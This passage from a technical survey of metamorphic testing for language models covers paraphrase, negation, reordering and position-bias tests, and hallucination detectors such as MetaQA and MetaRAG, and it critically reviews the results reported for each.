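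Even the looser relation does not hold if the system has to calculate with the number. Changing 1987 to 1992 changes the correct answer to "How old was the museum in 2000?" from 13 years to 8. The first answer does not contain 1987, so there is nothing to substitute, and the relation wrongly requires 13 years both times.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) describes tests on school mathematics problems. The researchers replaced the characters' names in 341 problems and rewrote numbers in another 336 without changing their value, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". Neither change affects the correct answer, and the researchers discarded any pair of original and altered problems that the change had made ambiguous.

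They count a *flip* if the model solves the original problem q but not the altered problem q′. With a* for the correct answer, and with 1[...] equal to 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, the definition is

$$\mathrm{flip}(q, q') = 1[f(q) = a^*] \cdot 1[f(q') \neq a^*]$$

Counting flips requires the correct answer, so it is stricter than a metamorphic relation. A metamorphic tester would report a violation whenever f(q) and f(q′) differ, including when the model gets the original wrong and the altered version right. That case also shows sensitivity to names, but it does not count as a flip.

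### Paraphrase, back-translation and the passive

MR-51, paraphrase the text, requires an equivalent output after the whole text is reworded, as in the earlier example of the flute player. Ribeiro and colleagues paired questions with paraphrases, such as "Can I gain weight from not eating enough?" and "Do you think I can gain weight from not eating enough?". A model should label each pair as duplicates, but BERT failed in 69.0% of cases and RoBERTa in 25.0%. Both models were more accurate than humans on the standard benchmark for detecting duplicate questions.

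Paraphrase relations do not hold when the task depends on wording. "Gimme the report" and "Could you please send me the report?" make the same request, but a system that rates politeness should rate them differently.

A tester without a paraphrasing tool can translate the text into another language and back. MR-120 requires a question-answering system to give an equivalent answer afterwards. For example, "How many people live in Lyon?" might come back as "What is the population of Lyon?". A translation mistake can cause a false alarm. Some distinctions may also be lost in translation. Finnish has one word for "he" and "she", so "When did she join the company?" could come back from Finnish as "When did he join the company?". If the passage mentions a man and a woman who joined in different years, the correct answer changes.

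MR-136 changes a sentence from active to passive, or the other way round, and requires an equivalent output. For example, "Does Anna love Benjamin?" becomes "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?". Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether models recognise such pairs as duplicates. BERT failed 65.8% of the time and RoBERTa 98.6%.

Changing a question from active to passive can alter its meaning, especially when it contains words such as "all" and "two". "Do all the students speak two languages?" suggests that the two languages can differ from student to student, while "Are two languages spoken by all the students?" can mean the same two for everyone. In a class where everyone is bilingual but no two languages are common to all, the answer to the first question would be yes and the answer to the second would be no.

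### Irrelevant text

The last group adds text to the original without changing it. MR-83 adds an irrelevant sentence at the beginning, MR-84 adds one at the end, and both require an equivalent output. For example, a tester might take the problem "Tom has three apples and buys two more. How many does he have?" and add "His sister is nine years old". The answer should still be five.

These additions can make a system fail on text it otherwise handles well. Adding random links and user names changed Amazon's sentiment result for almost a quarter of the tweets. When Ribeiro and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to a passage, BERT changed 9.8% of its answers about the passage. Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant details in mathematical word problems also made large language models considerably less accurate.

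Whether a sentence is irrelevant depends on the task. "The soup was cold" has nothing to do with the plot of a film, but it may rightly lower the sentiment score of a review. Cho and colleagues took their extra sentences from a website that generates random ones, and tested MR-84 on three of their four tasks, leaving out sentiment analysis. In an inference task, the tester also has to add the sentence to the right part of the input. If the premise is "A man is playing the flute", the hypothesis "A man is making music" follows from it, and still does if the tester adds "The shop closes at six" to the premise. If the tester adds that sentence to the hypothesis instead, the label should change from "entailment" to "neutral", because the premise does not mention a shop.

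### Checking that a change is harmless

Because these relations have many exceptions, some recent studies check the altered inputs before using them. *Brittlebench* (2026), a set of tests for sensitivity to prompts, counts an alteration as meaning-preserving if it does not change the expected answer or remove information that the model needs. This standard depends on the task, so it suits the problem with synonyms in sentiment analysis. The study used a language model to judge 100 examples of each kind of alteration on each benchmark.

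Checking a sample of altered inputs can show that a kind of alteration usually leaves the correct answer unchanged, but any bad examples outside the sample remain in the test. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* describes a stricter procedure, in which every altered input must pass a check before it is used. The alterations include adding increasing amounts of unnecessary text, and the expected answer is the same at every level.

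The original difficulty also affects both checks. A language model used to decide whether the meaning has changed may make the same mistakes as the model under test.

### Newer studies of prompts and opinions

Cho and colleagues alter only the text and keep the task prompt fixed. Many newer studies also alter the prompt, because a chatbot's users write their own instructions. Sontesadisai, Sae-Ngow and colleagues (2025), in *PromptOps*, describe a tool that generates the variations for such tests. The tester defines the prompts and assembles the test cases by visual programming. The tool covers fairness and logical consistency as well as robustness.

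*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to reword each instruction in five ways. One is a thorough paraphrase that keeps the meaning of the task. Another changes the style, for example to that of a lawyer, an academic or a casual speaker. A change of style makes the output relation harder to state, because a model may reasonably answer a casual request in a casual tone. A tester should therefore require the same content but not the same wording.

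*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares factual questions with questions about beliefs and values. The alterations include typing errors, paraphrases and changes of layout, and the model must choose one of the labelled options. The researchers set the *temperature*, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to 0, so that a changed answer is due to the alteration and not to chance.

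They count any switch between options as a failure of robustness, but interpret it differently for factual questions and questions about values. If a model gives two different answers to a factual question, at least one must be wrong. A question about values may have no right answer to use as a label, but an equivalence relation can still test whether the model answers consistently. If the model agrees with a statement and then disagrees with a paraphrase of it, neither answer is good evidence of what values the model has.

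### The same reasoning for the same problem

A model can reach the same answer by different steps. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2025 paper in which de Curtò and de Zarzà compared models' written reasoning on scientific problems before and after rewording the problems. De Curtò and de Zarzà found that a model's overall accuracy could be a poor guide to the quality of its individual steps.

In a follow-up, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested seven models on 19 problems from subjects such as physics, economics and statistics. They used eight versions of each problem:

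- the original, unchanged
- a paraphrase
- the same facts in another order
- a longer version with explanations
- a shorter version
- the problem set as an academic exercise
- the problem set in a business
- the problem with a contrasting scenario or a common misconception added

To compare solutions, they convert each one into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The score of a solution s is the cosine similarity between its list, $e_s$, and the list for a reference solution, $e_{s^*}$:

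$$\mathrm{Score}(s, s^*) = \frac{e_s \cdot e_{s^*}}{\lVert e_s \rVert\, \lVert e_{s^*} \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. A response counts as stable if rewording the problem changes the score by less than 0.05. For example, if a model scores 0.67 on the original and 0.60 on the paraphrase, its response is unstable. They also compare the reasoning before the change directly with the reasoning after it. This comparison needs no reference solution, so it is closer to an ordinary metamorphic test.

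| Model | Stable responses | Similarity of reasoning | Average change in score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79.6% | 0.914 | 0.049 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 69.7% | 0.891 | 0.072 | 0.529 |
| Hermes-4-70B | 50.7% | 0.832 | 0.086 | 0.667 |
| Hermes-4-405B | 67.1% | 0.878 | 0.109 | 0.618 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.0% | 0.527 | 0.211 | 0.445 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.5% | 0.772 | 0.143 | 0.441 |
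| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 67.1% | 0.783 | 0.107 | 0.470 |

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust than smaller ones of the same family. Their figures support this only for Qwen3, where the smaller model does better on all three measures of stability. The larger gpt-oss model does better than the smaller one on all three. The larger Hermes model has more stable responses and more similar reasoning, but its score changes more on average, and the overall difference between the two Hermes models is not statistically significant. The results support the weaker conclusion that size is a poor guide to robustness.

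Another weakness of the scores is that they measure resemblance to the reference solution rather than correctness. A solution with one wrong digit could still score highly. A correct solution to the business version of a problem could lose points for discussing lorries and warehouses, although the typical score hardly differed between the academic and business versions.

The contrasting scenarios had the clearest effect. They lowered every model's average score, by 0.088 for the smaller Qwen3 model and by 0.449 for gpt-oss-120b. But a good solution might well mention the contrast, which would make it less similar to the reference. De Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that this alteration does not strictly preserve the meaning, and call it a stress test. A lower score here is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a lower score after a paraphrase.

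They also ran each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some responses would have differed by chance even if the problem had not changed. Cho and colleagues' catalogue includes a relation for measuring this, MR-49, in which the tester submits the same text twice and requires equivalent outputs. In their own experiments, about 10% of the test groups for MR-49 violated it.

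## Changes that should alter the answer: negation, antonyms and stronger wording

A sentiment classifier that printed "positive" for every review would pass every test in which the answer should stay the same. To catch it, a tester needs tests that change the input in ways that should alter the answer. Cho and colleagues found that "difference" is the second most common output relation in their catalogue, after equivalence. Some relations are more specific and require the opposite answer or a shift in a stated direction.

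A change meant to alter the right answer, such as a negation, causes a false alarm if it accidentally leaves that answer the same. Paraphrases have the opposite problem, since they cause false alarms when they accidentally change the right answer.

### Adding "not" to a question or a review

MR-133 adds a negation to a yes-or-no question and requires a different answer. It works well on statements that a system must judge true or false. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, so "Paris is not the capital of France" must be false. With only two possible answers, a different answer is also the opposite answer. (If the system gives probabilities, those of the two statements should add up to 1.)

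Questions are harder to negate. "Isn't Paris the capital of France?" contains a negation, but English speakers use it to ask for confirmation, so the right answer is still "yes". A program that negated questions by adding "n't" to the verb would wrongly report that answer as a fault. "Is it false that Paris is the capital of France?" is clumsy but avoids the problem, because the right answer is "no".

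MR-97 does the same for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the question is "Which of these is a mammal?" and the options are a whale, a trout and an eagle. Changing the question to "Which of these is not a mammal?" makes the whale wrong and both the trout and the eagle correct.

MR-152, a relation for sentiment analysis, adds a negation to a text. For example, "The food was good" becomes "The food was not good". Whether the sentiment changes depends on the *scope* of the negation, the part of the sentence it applies to. In "The hotel, which is not near the station, was lovely", the negation applies only to the location, so the review is still positive. Scope can also be ambiguous. "I didn't leave because of the food" could mean that the food persuaded the writer to stay, or that the writer left for some other reason.

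Even negating the right word may not reverse the sentiment. On a scale of "terrible", "bad", "acceptable", "good" and "excellent", "not excellent" rules out only the top, so a film that is not excellent may still be good, and the label "positive" may still be right. "Not bad" usually means somewhere between acceptable and good. A classifier could reasonably call it neutral or positive, so a test that accepted only "positive" would be too strict. However, people normally use "not good" to mean "bad", not merely "acceptable".

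If the system outputs a score, a directional relation is safer. Denying a positive word should lower the score, and denying a negative word should raise it. This relation also has exceptions, such as "not just good but superb".

A transformation can also reverse the meaning twice. If a program turns "The room was clean" into "The room was not dirty", it has added a negation and replaced a word with its opposite, so the sentiment should stay much the same. Language models also make this mistake when they write negations for a test.

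### Negating the hypothesis

In natural language inference, MR-76 adds a negation to the hypothesis and requires the "opposite" answer. Because negation swaps true and false, "entailment" should become "contradiction" and vice versa, while "neutral" should stay the same.

Here is how this works for the premise "The man is playing the flute":

| Source answer | Hypothesis | Negated hypothesis | Correct follow-up answer | Is "must differ" right? | Is "must be opposite" right? |
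|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The man is making music | The man is not making music | Contradiction | Yes, but "neutral" would also pass | Yes |
| Contradiction | The man is asleep | The man is not asleep | Entailment | Yes, but "neutral" would also pass | Yes, if the negation covers the whole hypothesis |
| Neutral | The man is playing at a concert | The man is not playing at a concert | Neutral | No | "Neutral" has no opposite |

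In the last row, the premise does not specify where the man is, so it cannot establish either that he is at a concert or that he isn't. A tester who required the answer to change would report every correct response to such a pair as a fault.

The condition in the second row matters because a "not" next to the verb often negates only part of the hypothesis. For example, the premise "Exactly half of the students passed" contradicts "All of the students passed" and entails its full negation, "Not all of the students passed". But a program might produce "All of the students did not pass", which can mean that nobody passed, in which case the correct answer is still "contradiction".

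Other contradictions remain when one of the sentences is negated, because the sentence and its negation presuppose the same thing. "Maria has never smoked" contradicts "Maria has stopped smoking". It also seems to contradict "Maria hasn't stopped smoking", which normally implies that she still smokes.

Negating the hypothesis can also leave an entailment label unchanged. For example, "Exactly half of the students passed" entails both "Some of the students passed" and "Some of the students did not pass". Putting "It is not true that" in front of the hypothesis avoids most of these problems but makes the English less natural.

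### Antonyms and missing keywords

MR-10 replaces words with their antonyms and requires a different output. An antonym is usually not the same as a negation, since soup that is not hot is not necessarily cold. If the soup is lukewarm, the correct answer to both "Is the soup hot?" and "Is the soup cold?" is "no". The relation is therefore reliable when the correct answer to the source question is "yes", because the soup cannot be both hot and cold, but not when that answer is "no".

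The catalogue has several narrower relations of this kind. MR-130 replaces only the first adjective, MR-104 replaces a comparative such as "taller", and MR-132 swaps "before" and "after". MR-131 changes the tense of a question and also requires a different answer, although "yes" may be correct for both "Does the museum open on Sundays?" and "Did the museum open on Sundays?" MR-155, which is for sentiment analysis, changes the tense but requires an equivalent output.

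MR-34 removes keywords from the input and requires a different output. If a tester removes "Mozart" from "Where was Mozart born?", the question no longer identifies a person, so the system should not answer "Salzburg". But that answer would still be reasonable if the question came with a passage entirely about Mozart. Similarly, in sentiment analysis, "a brilliant, moving film" is still praise without "brilliant", so the label should stay the same.

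### Why "different" is a weak requirement

A difference relation rules out only the answer that the system gave before. With two labels, only the other label passes. With three, two labels pass, of which at most one is normally right, and a system that chose labels at random would pass two-thirds of the time. With free text, almost any answer passes. For example, if a system correctly answers "Salzburg" and the answer to the changed question should be "Vienna", then "Berlin" also passes. PatInv has the same weakness in machine translation.

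The results of Cho and colleagues show how often wrong answers get through. They compared the answers to the source inputs with existing labels. In 37% of the test groups for MR-152, the first answer did not match the label, and more than half of these groups still passed. (Some of the mismatches were acceptable answers, because relation extraction often allows several.)

A tester can make the test stricter by specifying the new answer. In natural language inference, the test can require "entailment" to become "contradiction", so "neutral" fails. In sentiment analysis, the tester can specify whether the sentiment should become more positive or more negative.

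### Stronger wording

Three relations for sentiment analysis make the wording more emphatic and require a stronger result. MR-150 replaces full stops with exclamation marks, MR-151 adds emphasising adverbs such as "really", and MR-154 puts nouns and adjectives in capitals. A positive text should become more positive and a negative text more negative. If s(x) is the sentiment score on a scale from −1 to 1, and x′ is the more emphatic text, this can be written as

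$$s(x) > 0 \Rightarrow s(x') \ge s(x), \qquad s(x) < 0 \Rightarrow s(x') \le s(x)$$

The choice between "at least as strong" and "strictly stronger" affects what the test can find. A system that already gives "The food was superb." a score of 1 cannot go higher, so a strict requirement would cause a false alarm. The looser requirement used here avoids this, but it also passes a system that ignores exclamation marks. One compromise is to require a strictly stronger score but leave out texts that already score near either end of the scale.

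The relations can also interfere with negation. Adding "really" to "The food was not good" gives "The food was not really good", which is milder. Capitalizing two of the words gives "The FOOD was not GOOD", which is harsher. A system that reacted to "GOOD" but overlooked "not" would score the sentence higher, and MR-154 would expose the fault.

MR-163 adds positive sentences one at a time and requires the score to rise gradually, and MR-164 does the reverse with negative ones. Whether they hold depends on what the score measures. Adding "The seats were fine" to "This is the best film I have ever seen" would raise a score that measures total praise but lower one that measures average praise.

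### How often language models fail these tests

Cho and colleagues ran six of these relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, a model based on Mixtral. In the table, "All four" means the tasks of question answering, inference, sentiment analysis and relation extraction.

| Relation | Tasks | Test groups | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR-10, replace words with antonyms | All four | 18,131 | 27% |
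| MR-34, remove keywords | All four | 23,284 | 39% |
| MR-152, add a negation | All four | 19,997 | 27% |
| MR-150, add exclamation marks | Sentiment | 3,013 | 13% |
| MR-151, add emphasising adverbs | Sentiment | 3,013 | 14% |
| MR-154, use capitals | Sentiment | 3,013 | 21% |

The three difference relations have high failure rates compared with the 18% average over all 36 relations that Cho and colleagues tested. The models didn't necessarily misunderstand more than a quarter of the negations, because some violations of MR-152 may be correct behaviour. That relation comes from sentiment analysis, and in inference a neutral pair should stay neutral. The result for MR-154 is better evidence of faults, because they list it among the relations with a high failure rate and few false alarms.

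The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models handle negation. The rates are also not comparable with CheckList's older results for negated sentences, because those sentences had known labels and a system could fail without changing its answer.

### MetaQA: negating the model's own answer

A tester can also apply negation to what a model has just said. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, use this to look for *hallucinations*, by which they mean answers that conflict with established facts. Their method, MetaQA, needs the wider definition of a metamorphic relation, because the follow-up inputs depend on the first output. The same model carries out each of the first three steps:

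1. Answer the question in a short sentence, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan".
2. Write several sentences with the same meaning ("Japan holds baseball as its most widely embraced sport") and several that deny it ("The most popular sport in Japan is not baseball").
3. Judge each new sentence separately, answering "yes" if it is true, "no" if it is false, or "not sure".
4. Convert the verdicts into penalties and average them. This step is simple arithmetic.

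If the original answer is correct, the model should accept every rewording and reject every denial. The penalties are:

| Verdict | Rewording | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Not sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | 1 | 0 |

With N rewordings and M denials, and with $p_i$ and $q_j$ for their penalties, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i + \sum_{j=1}^{M} q_j}{N + M}$$

MetaQA reports a hallucination if S reaches a threshold, normally 0.5.

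In one example, the question is what percentage of the brain a human typically uses, and the model gives the popular but false answer of about 10%. Yang and colleagues print five of the sentences that the model then wrote:

| Sentence | Intended as | Verdict | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average, humans use approximately 10% of their brain capacity | Rewording | No | 1 |
| The common estimate suggests that humans make use of around 10% of their brains | Rewording | No | 1 |
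| Humans typically use more than 10% of their brains | Denial | Yes | 1 |
| 90% of their brains are typically unused by humans | Denial | No | 0 |
| It is not common for humans to only use about 10% of their brains | Denial | Yes | 1 |

These five give a score of 4/5, or 0.8, and Yang and colleagues report 0.75 for the full set. The model gave the myth as its answer but labelled it false when asked to judge it. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that repeats the same question and compares the answers, mostly received the same myth and produced a score of only 0.2.

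The fourth sentence should deny the answer but restates it, because leaving 90% unused is the same as using 10%. Here the mistake lowers the score only slightly. If the original answer had been true, the model would rightly have accepted the sentence, and MetaQA would have counted that as a sign of hallucination. Yang and colleagues call this mistake a double negation and found it several times, even though they had warned the model against it in their instructions.

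They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 1,582 questions. Of these, 817 came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; 610 from HotpotQA, where the answer often requires combining facts; and 155 from FreshQA, which tests up-to-date knowledge. Before testing, they had to add newly verified correct answers to 238 of the TruthfulQA questions. The table gives the results for GPT-4o. *Recall* is the share of false answers that a method detects, and *F1* combines precision and recall into one figure between 0 and 1.

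| Questions | MetaQA precision | MetaQA recall | MetaQA F1 | SelfCheckGPT precision | SelfCheckGPT recall | SelfCheckGPT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.739 | 0.459 | 0.567 | 0.615 | 0.216 | 0.320 |
| HotpotQA | 0.758 | 0.581 | 0.658 | 0.690 | 0.465 | 0.556 |
| FreshQA | 0.600 | 0.471 | 0.527 | 0.571 | 0.235 | 0.333 |

MetaQA did better than SelfCheckGPT on every measure here, and its average F1 was also higher on the other three models (0.435 against 0.205 on Mistral, for example). But MetaQA still missed more than half of GPT-4o's false answers on two of the three sets, and about a quarter to two-fifths of the answers it flagged as false were correct. It also used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as answering the question once.

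### MetaRAG: checking single facts against retrieved text

Many companies use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) to connect a language model to their own documents. When a user asks a question, the software retrieves relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model may still add something that the passages do not support. *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) adapts MetaQA to find such additions.

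They make two main changes. The model that judges the reworded and negated sentences compares them with the retrieved passages instead of relying on its own knowledge. The method also splits the answer into single facts and scores each one separately, with the same penalties as before. The score of the whole answer is that of its worst fact:

$$H = \max_i S_i$$

An average would let nine correct facts hide one invention.

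Suppose the passage reads "The museum opened in 1987 and has 40 rooms", and the answer is "The museum opened in 1990 and has 40 rooms". The claim about the rooms scores 0. The judge should reject every rewording of the claim about the date and accept every denial of it, so that claim scores 1. The answer as a whole also scores 1.

If the answer is "The museum opened in 1987 and has a café", the correct verdict is "not sure" for both the rewordings and the denials, because the passage does not mention a café. The score is then exactly 0.5, which is also the threshold that Sok and colleagues use. One version of their rule flags only scores above the threshold, while the other also flags scores equal to it. Under the first version, the method would miss every purely invented detail even if the judge worked perfectly.

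A useful negation must contradict the original statement without adding new information. Under the prompt's instructions for writing negations, "Einstein was not born in Germany" is an acceptable negation of "Einstein was born in Germany". "Einstein visited Germany" is not acceptable because it does not contradict the original, and neither is "Einstein was born in Austria", because it adds new information. Like an antonym, the Austria sentence conflicts with the original, but both could be false.

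Sok and colleagues tested 26 configurations on 67 answers about 23 internal company documents. Human annotators had marked 31 of the answers as hallucinated. The best configuration reached an F1 of 0.939, and the most successful ones averaged between 0.91 and 0.94 over five runs. These scores are much higher than MetaQA's, but judging is easier when the evidence is provided. The set is also small, and Sok and colleagues used the same answers to choose the best configurations and to report their scores. The annotators reviewed labels proposed by a language model, which may have favoured a method that relies on a similar model.

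All 26 configurations used at least two rewordings and two denials of each fact, so the results do not show whether these work better than checking the original fact directly. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses neither. Its method splits the answer into claims, compares each claim with short overlapping stretches of the retrieved text, and then checks it again against the whole text. It labels each claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless, and cites the sentences that support or contradict it. A baseless claim always counts as a violation, so the method would flag the café.

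On 408 answers from a public collection, Yu and colleagues report a precision of 0.845 and a recall of 0.718. They also re-annotated a set of 2,675 answers and found 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original annotators had marked. Scores based on the original labels may therefore be misleading, because they would penalize a method for finding a real hallucination that the annotators had missed.

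### Changing the documents

A test can also change the evidence a system draws on. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, alter the documents behind a RAG system and check whether its answers change accordingly. One of their 11 alterations adds a passage that contradicts the original fact. If a refund policy allows 30 days, for example, the new passage might give 14. The answer should then reflect the new passage or point out the conflict. This relation is stricter than requiring only a different answer, which "60 days" would satisfy.

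They generated 28,500 altered cases from five sets of questions, four of them about financial documents. The contradictory passages had the highest violation rate in every set, between 11.5% and 27.6%, depending on the set and on whether the researchers altered the documents or only the retrieved text. Averaged over all alterations, the rates were between 4.9% and 10.2%.

Some of these violations are answers that changed when they should have stayed the same. For each case, a language model first decides whether the evidence for the original answer is still intact. If it decides that it is, a changed answer counts as a violation. The stricter relation applies fully only to the fifth set, which has answers in words. For the financial sets, Kim and colleagues compare the two numbers directly, which shows whether the answer changed but not whether the new figure is right. A system can also pass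 by declining to answer, provided the alteration did change the evidence.

### The same falsehood every time

MetaQA can detect a false answer only if the model later contradicts it. If a model says that humans use 10% of their brains, accepts every rewording of this claim and rejects every denial, the answer scores 0, the same as a true answer, and MetaQA misses the error.

Models are most likely to repeat falsehoods that are popular misconceptions, because these are common in their training text. Of the three datasets, MetaQA's recall was lowest on TruthfulQA, which is built around misconceptions, for both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. This fits the explanation, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

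MetaRAG has the same weakness. The judge treats the retrieved text as true, so an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated manual gets a score of 0. An answer based on a misreading of the manual also passes if the judge misreads it in the same way. Some configurations that Sok and colleagues tested combine the verdicts of four models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. This makes a shared misreading less likely but doesn't help detect errors that come from an outdated manual.

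The problem also occurs outside hallucination tests. In about 27% of all the test groups Cho and colleagues ran, the test passed even though the answer to the source input did not match the label.

Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by using labels to select questions. They keep a question only if the system answers it correctly with the documents and incorrectly without them in all ten trials. Compared with the known correct answers, their tests' verdicts had F1 scores between 0.927 and 1.000. The selection partly explains these high scores, because if the first answer is correct and should not change, a system that keeps it is also right. A tester without labels cannot select questions this way and would have to expect some wrong answers to pass.

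## Changes of order: sentences, answer options, premises and the two sides of a relation

A tester can also keep the words of an input and change only their order. Whether the answer should change depends on what moves. Swapping two sentences of a hotel review should not change the answer, but swapping the names in "Anna is Ben's mother" makes Ben the parent.

| What moves | What the output should do | When the relation does not hold |
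|---|---|---|
| Sentences of a text | Stay the same | The text tells a sequence of events |
| Options of a multiple-choice question | Name the same content, usually under a new letter | An option refers to other options, as in "Both A and B" |
| Premises of a reasoning problem | Reach the same conclusion | The premises also tell a story |
| The two sides of a relation | Stay the same if the relation is symmetrical, become the opposite if it is not | The two things are related in more than one way |

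### Shuffling sentences

MR-19 shuffles the sentences of a text, and MR-107 reverses the order of the sentences in a passage that accompanies a question. Both require an equivalent output. They work on texts that list separate facts, such as "The museum has forty rooms. The café sells soup. The shop closes at six."

Relations that reorder sentences don't work on a story. If a passage reads "Anna put the key in the drawer. Anna put the key in her bag", the key ends up in the bag, but if the sentences are reversed, it ends up in the drawer. The turns of a conversation are even harder to reorder, because most of them reply to earlier ones. Reordering can also change who a pronoun refers to. In "Maria called Ben. Tom arrived. He was angry", the angry man is probably Tom, but if the last two sentences are swapped, he is probably Ben.

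Cho and colleagues tested MR-19 on question answering and relation extraction, and 14% of 5,178 test groups violated it. The violation rate for resubmitting an unchanged text (MR-49) was 10%, but that figure covers four tasks, so the difference between the two rates does not measure the effect of shuffling.

Relations can also reorder clauses and phrases within a sentence. MR-121 moves an adverbial clause, so "When it rains, who closes the windows?" becomes "Who closes the windows when it rains?" MR-156 swaps the phrases around a joining word and requires the sentiment to stay the same. This requirement is doubtful for "but", because readers tend to give more weight to what follows it. "The room was small but the view was superb" sounds more like a recommendation than "The view was superb but the room was small".

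### Reordering answer options

A system that knows the answer to a multiple-choice question should choose the same content wherever it stands in the list. The comparator therefore has to convert each letter back into the text beside it. If $o_x(L)$ is the option beside letter L in input x, and x′ is the same question with its options reordered, the relation is

$$o_{x'}(f(x')) = o_x(f(x))$$

Suppose the question is "Which planet has the shortest year?" and a system answers as follows:

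| Options A to D | Answer | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars (source) | A | Mercury | – |
| Venus, Mercury, Earth, Mars | B | Mercury | Pass |
| Mars, Earth, Venus, Mercury | A | Mars | Violation |

A comparator that matched letters instead would get both follow-ups wrong.

Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so each source input has 23 possible follow-ups. Mercury stands beside each letter in six of the 24. Here is how four imaginary systems would do on the full set:

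| How the system answers | Times it picks A, B, C, D | Times it picks Mercury | Violations in 23 follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 0 |
| Always picks A | 24, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Guesses at random | About 6 each | About 6 | About 17 |
| Hesitates between Mercury and Venus, then takes whichever comes first | 12, 8, 4, 0 | 12 | 12 |

The system that always picks A has *position bias*, a preference for certain places in the list regardless of their content. Its failure rate is almost the same as the guesser's, but the tester can distinguish them by counting how often each system picks each letter. The tester can also repeat the question in the same order, since the biased system will give the same answer and the guesser usually won't.

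Testing all 24 orders of four answer options takes 24 runs per question. Rotating the list, by moving the first option to the end each time, takes only four runs and still puts every option beside every letter once.

A model's bias in answering multiple-choice questions might be towards the letter A or towards the first option in the list. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) isolates the effect of position by moving each option together with its letter, so a list might begin with "C. Earth".

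### Option order from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of questions. They compared the best and worst accuracy that reordering the answer options could produce. The gap was smallest for GPT-4 on logical deduction, where accuracy ranged from 84.2% to 97.3%, and largest for InstructGPT on the same questions, where it ranged from 24.6% to 98.7%.

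These gaps are larger than those reordering usually causes, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka chose the orders knowing the right answers. A model that guessed at random on all 24 orders of a question would almost certainly be right at least once and wrong at least once, so its gap would be close to 100 points even though it has no position bias.

They suggest that the position of the options determines the answer when a model is uncertain between its top two or three choices, as in the Mercury and Venus example. In support, they found that the gap was larger on sets where the models made more errors. Both models' answers were sensitive to order on a question that asks what most items in retail stores are, even when they are on sale, and offers both "overpriced" and "expensive". Showing the models worked examples first did not remove the effect.

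Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects. They put the correct option beside A for every question, then beside B, C and D. If $a_k$ is the accuracy with the correct option in place k, their measure is

$$\Delta = \max_k a_k - \min_k a_k$$

The table gives Δ in percentage points, measured without the long reasoning that some models can produce before answering. "Step by step" means that the prompt included "Let's think step by step". The Chinese and Arabic figures come from a smaller sample of 1,425 questions.

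| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step by step | Step by step, Chinese | Step by step, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
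| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias, but the pattern is weak apart from the smallest model, which is clearly the worst in English. When answering directly, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than its predecessor. The evidence that step-by-step prompting helps is better, since it reduced the gap for six of the eight models. GPT-5.2 gained nothing from it in English and had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, so a good result in one language is weak evidence of a good result in another.

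They also say that models that reason at length before answering are nearly immune to position bias. This claim is based on two DeepSeek models, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4, already had little bias to reduce.

A model can have a low Δ and still answer inconsistently. The random guesser would score about 25% in every place, which gives a Δ near 0, but it would violate the metamorphic relation in three-quarters of its test groups. A real model could also be equally accurate in all four places but get different questions wrong in each. To find such cases, a tester has to compare the answers question by question.

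Li and colleagues ran a similar test in which they gave the models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and put that one in five different positions. Earlier work had found that GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the document with the answer was in the middle. In the new test, the English gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and between 2.1 and 3.5 points for the other models.

### Questions from software-testing exams

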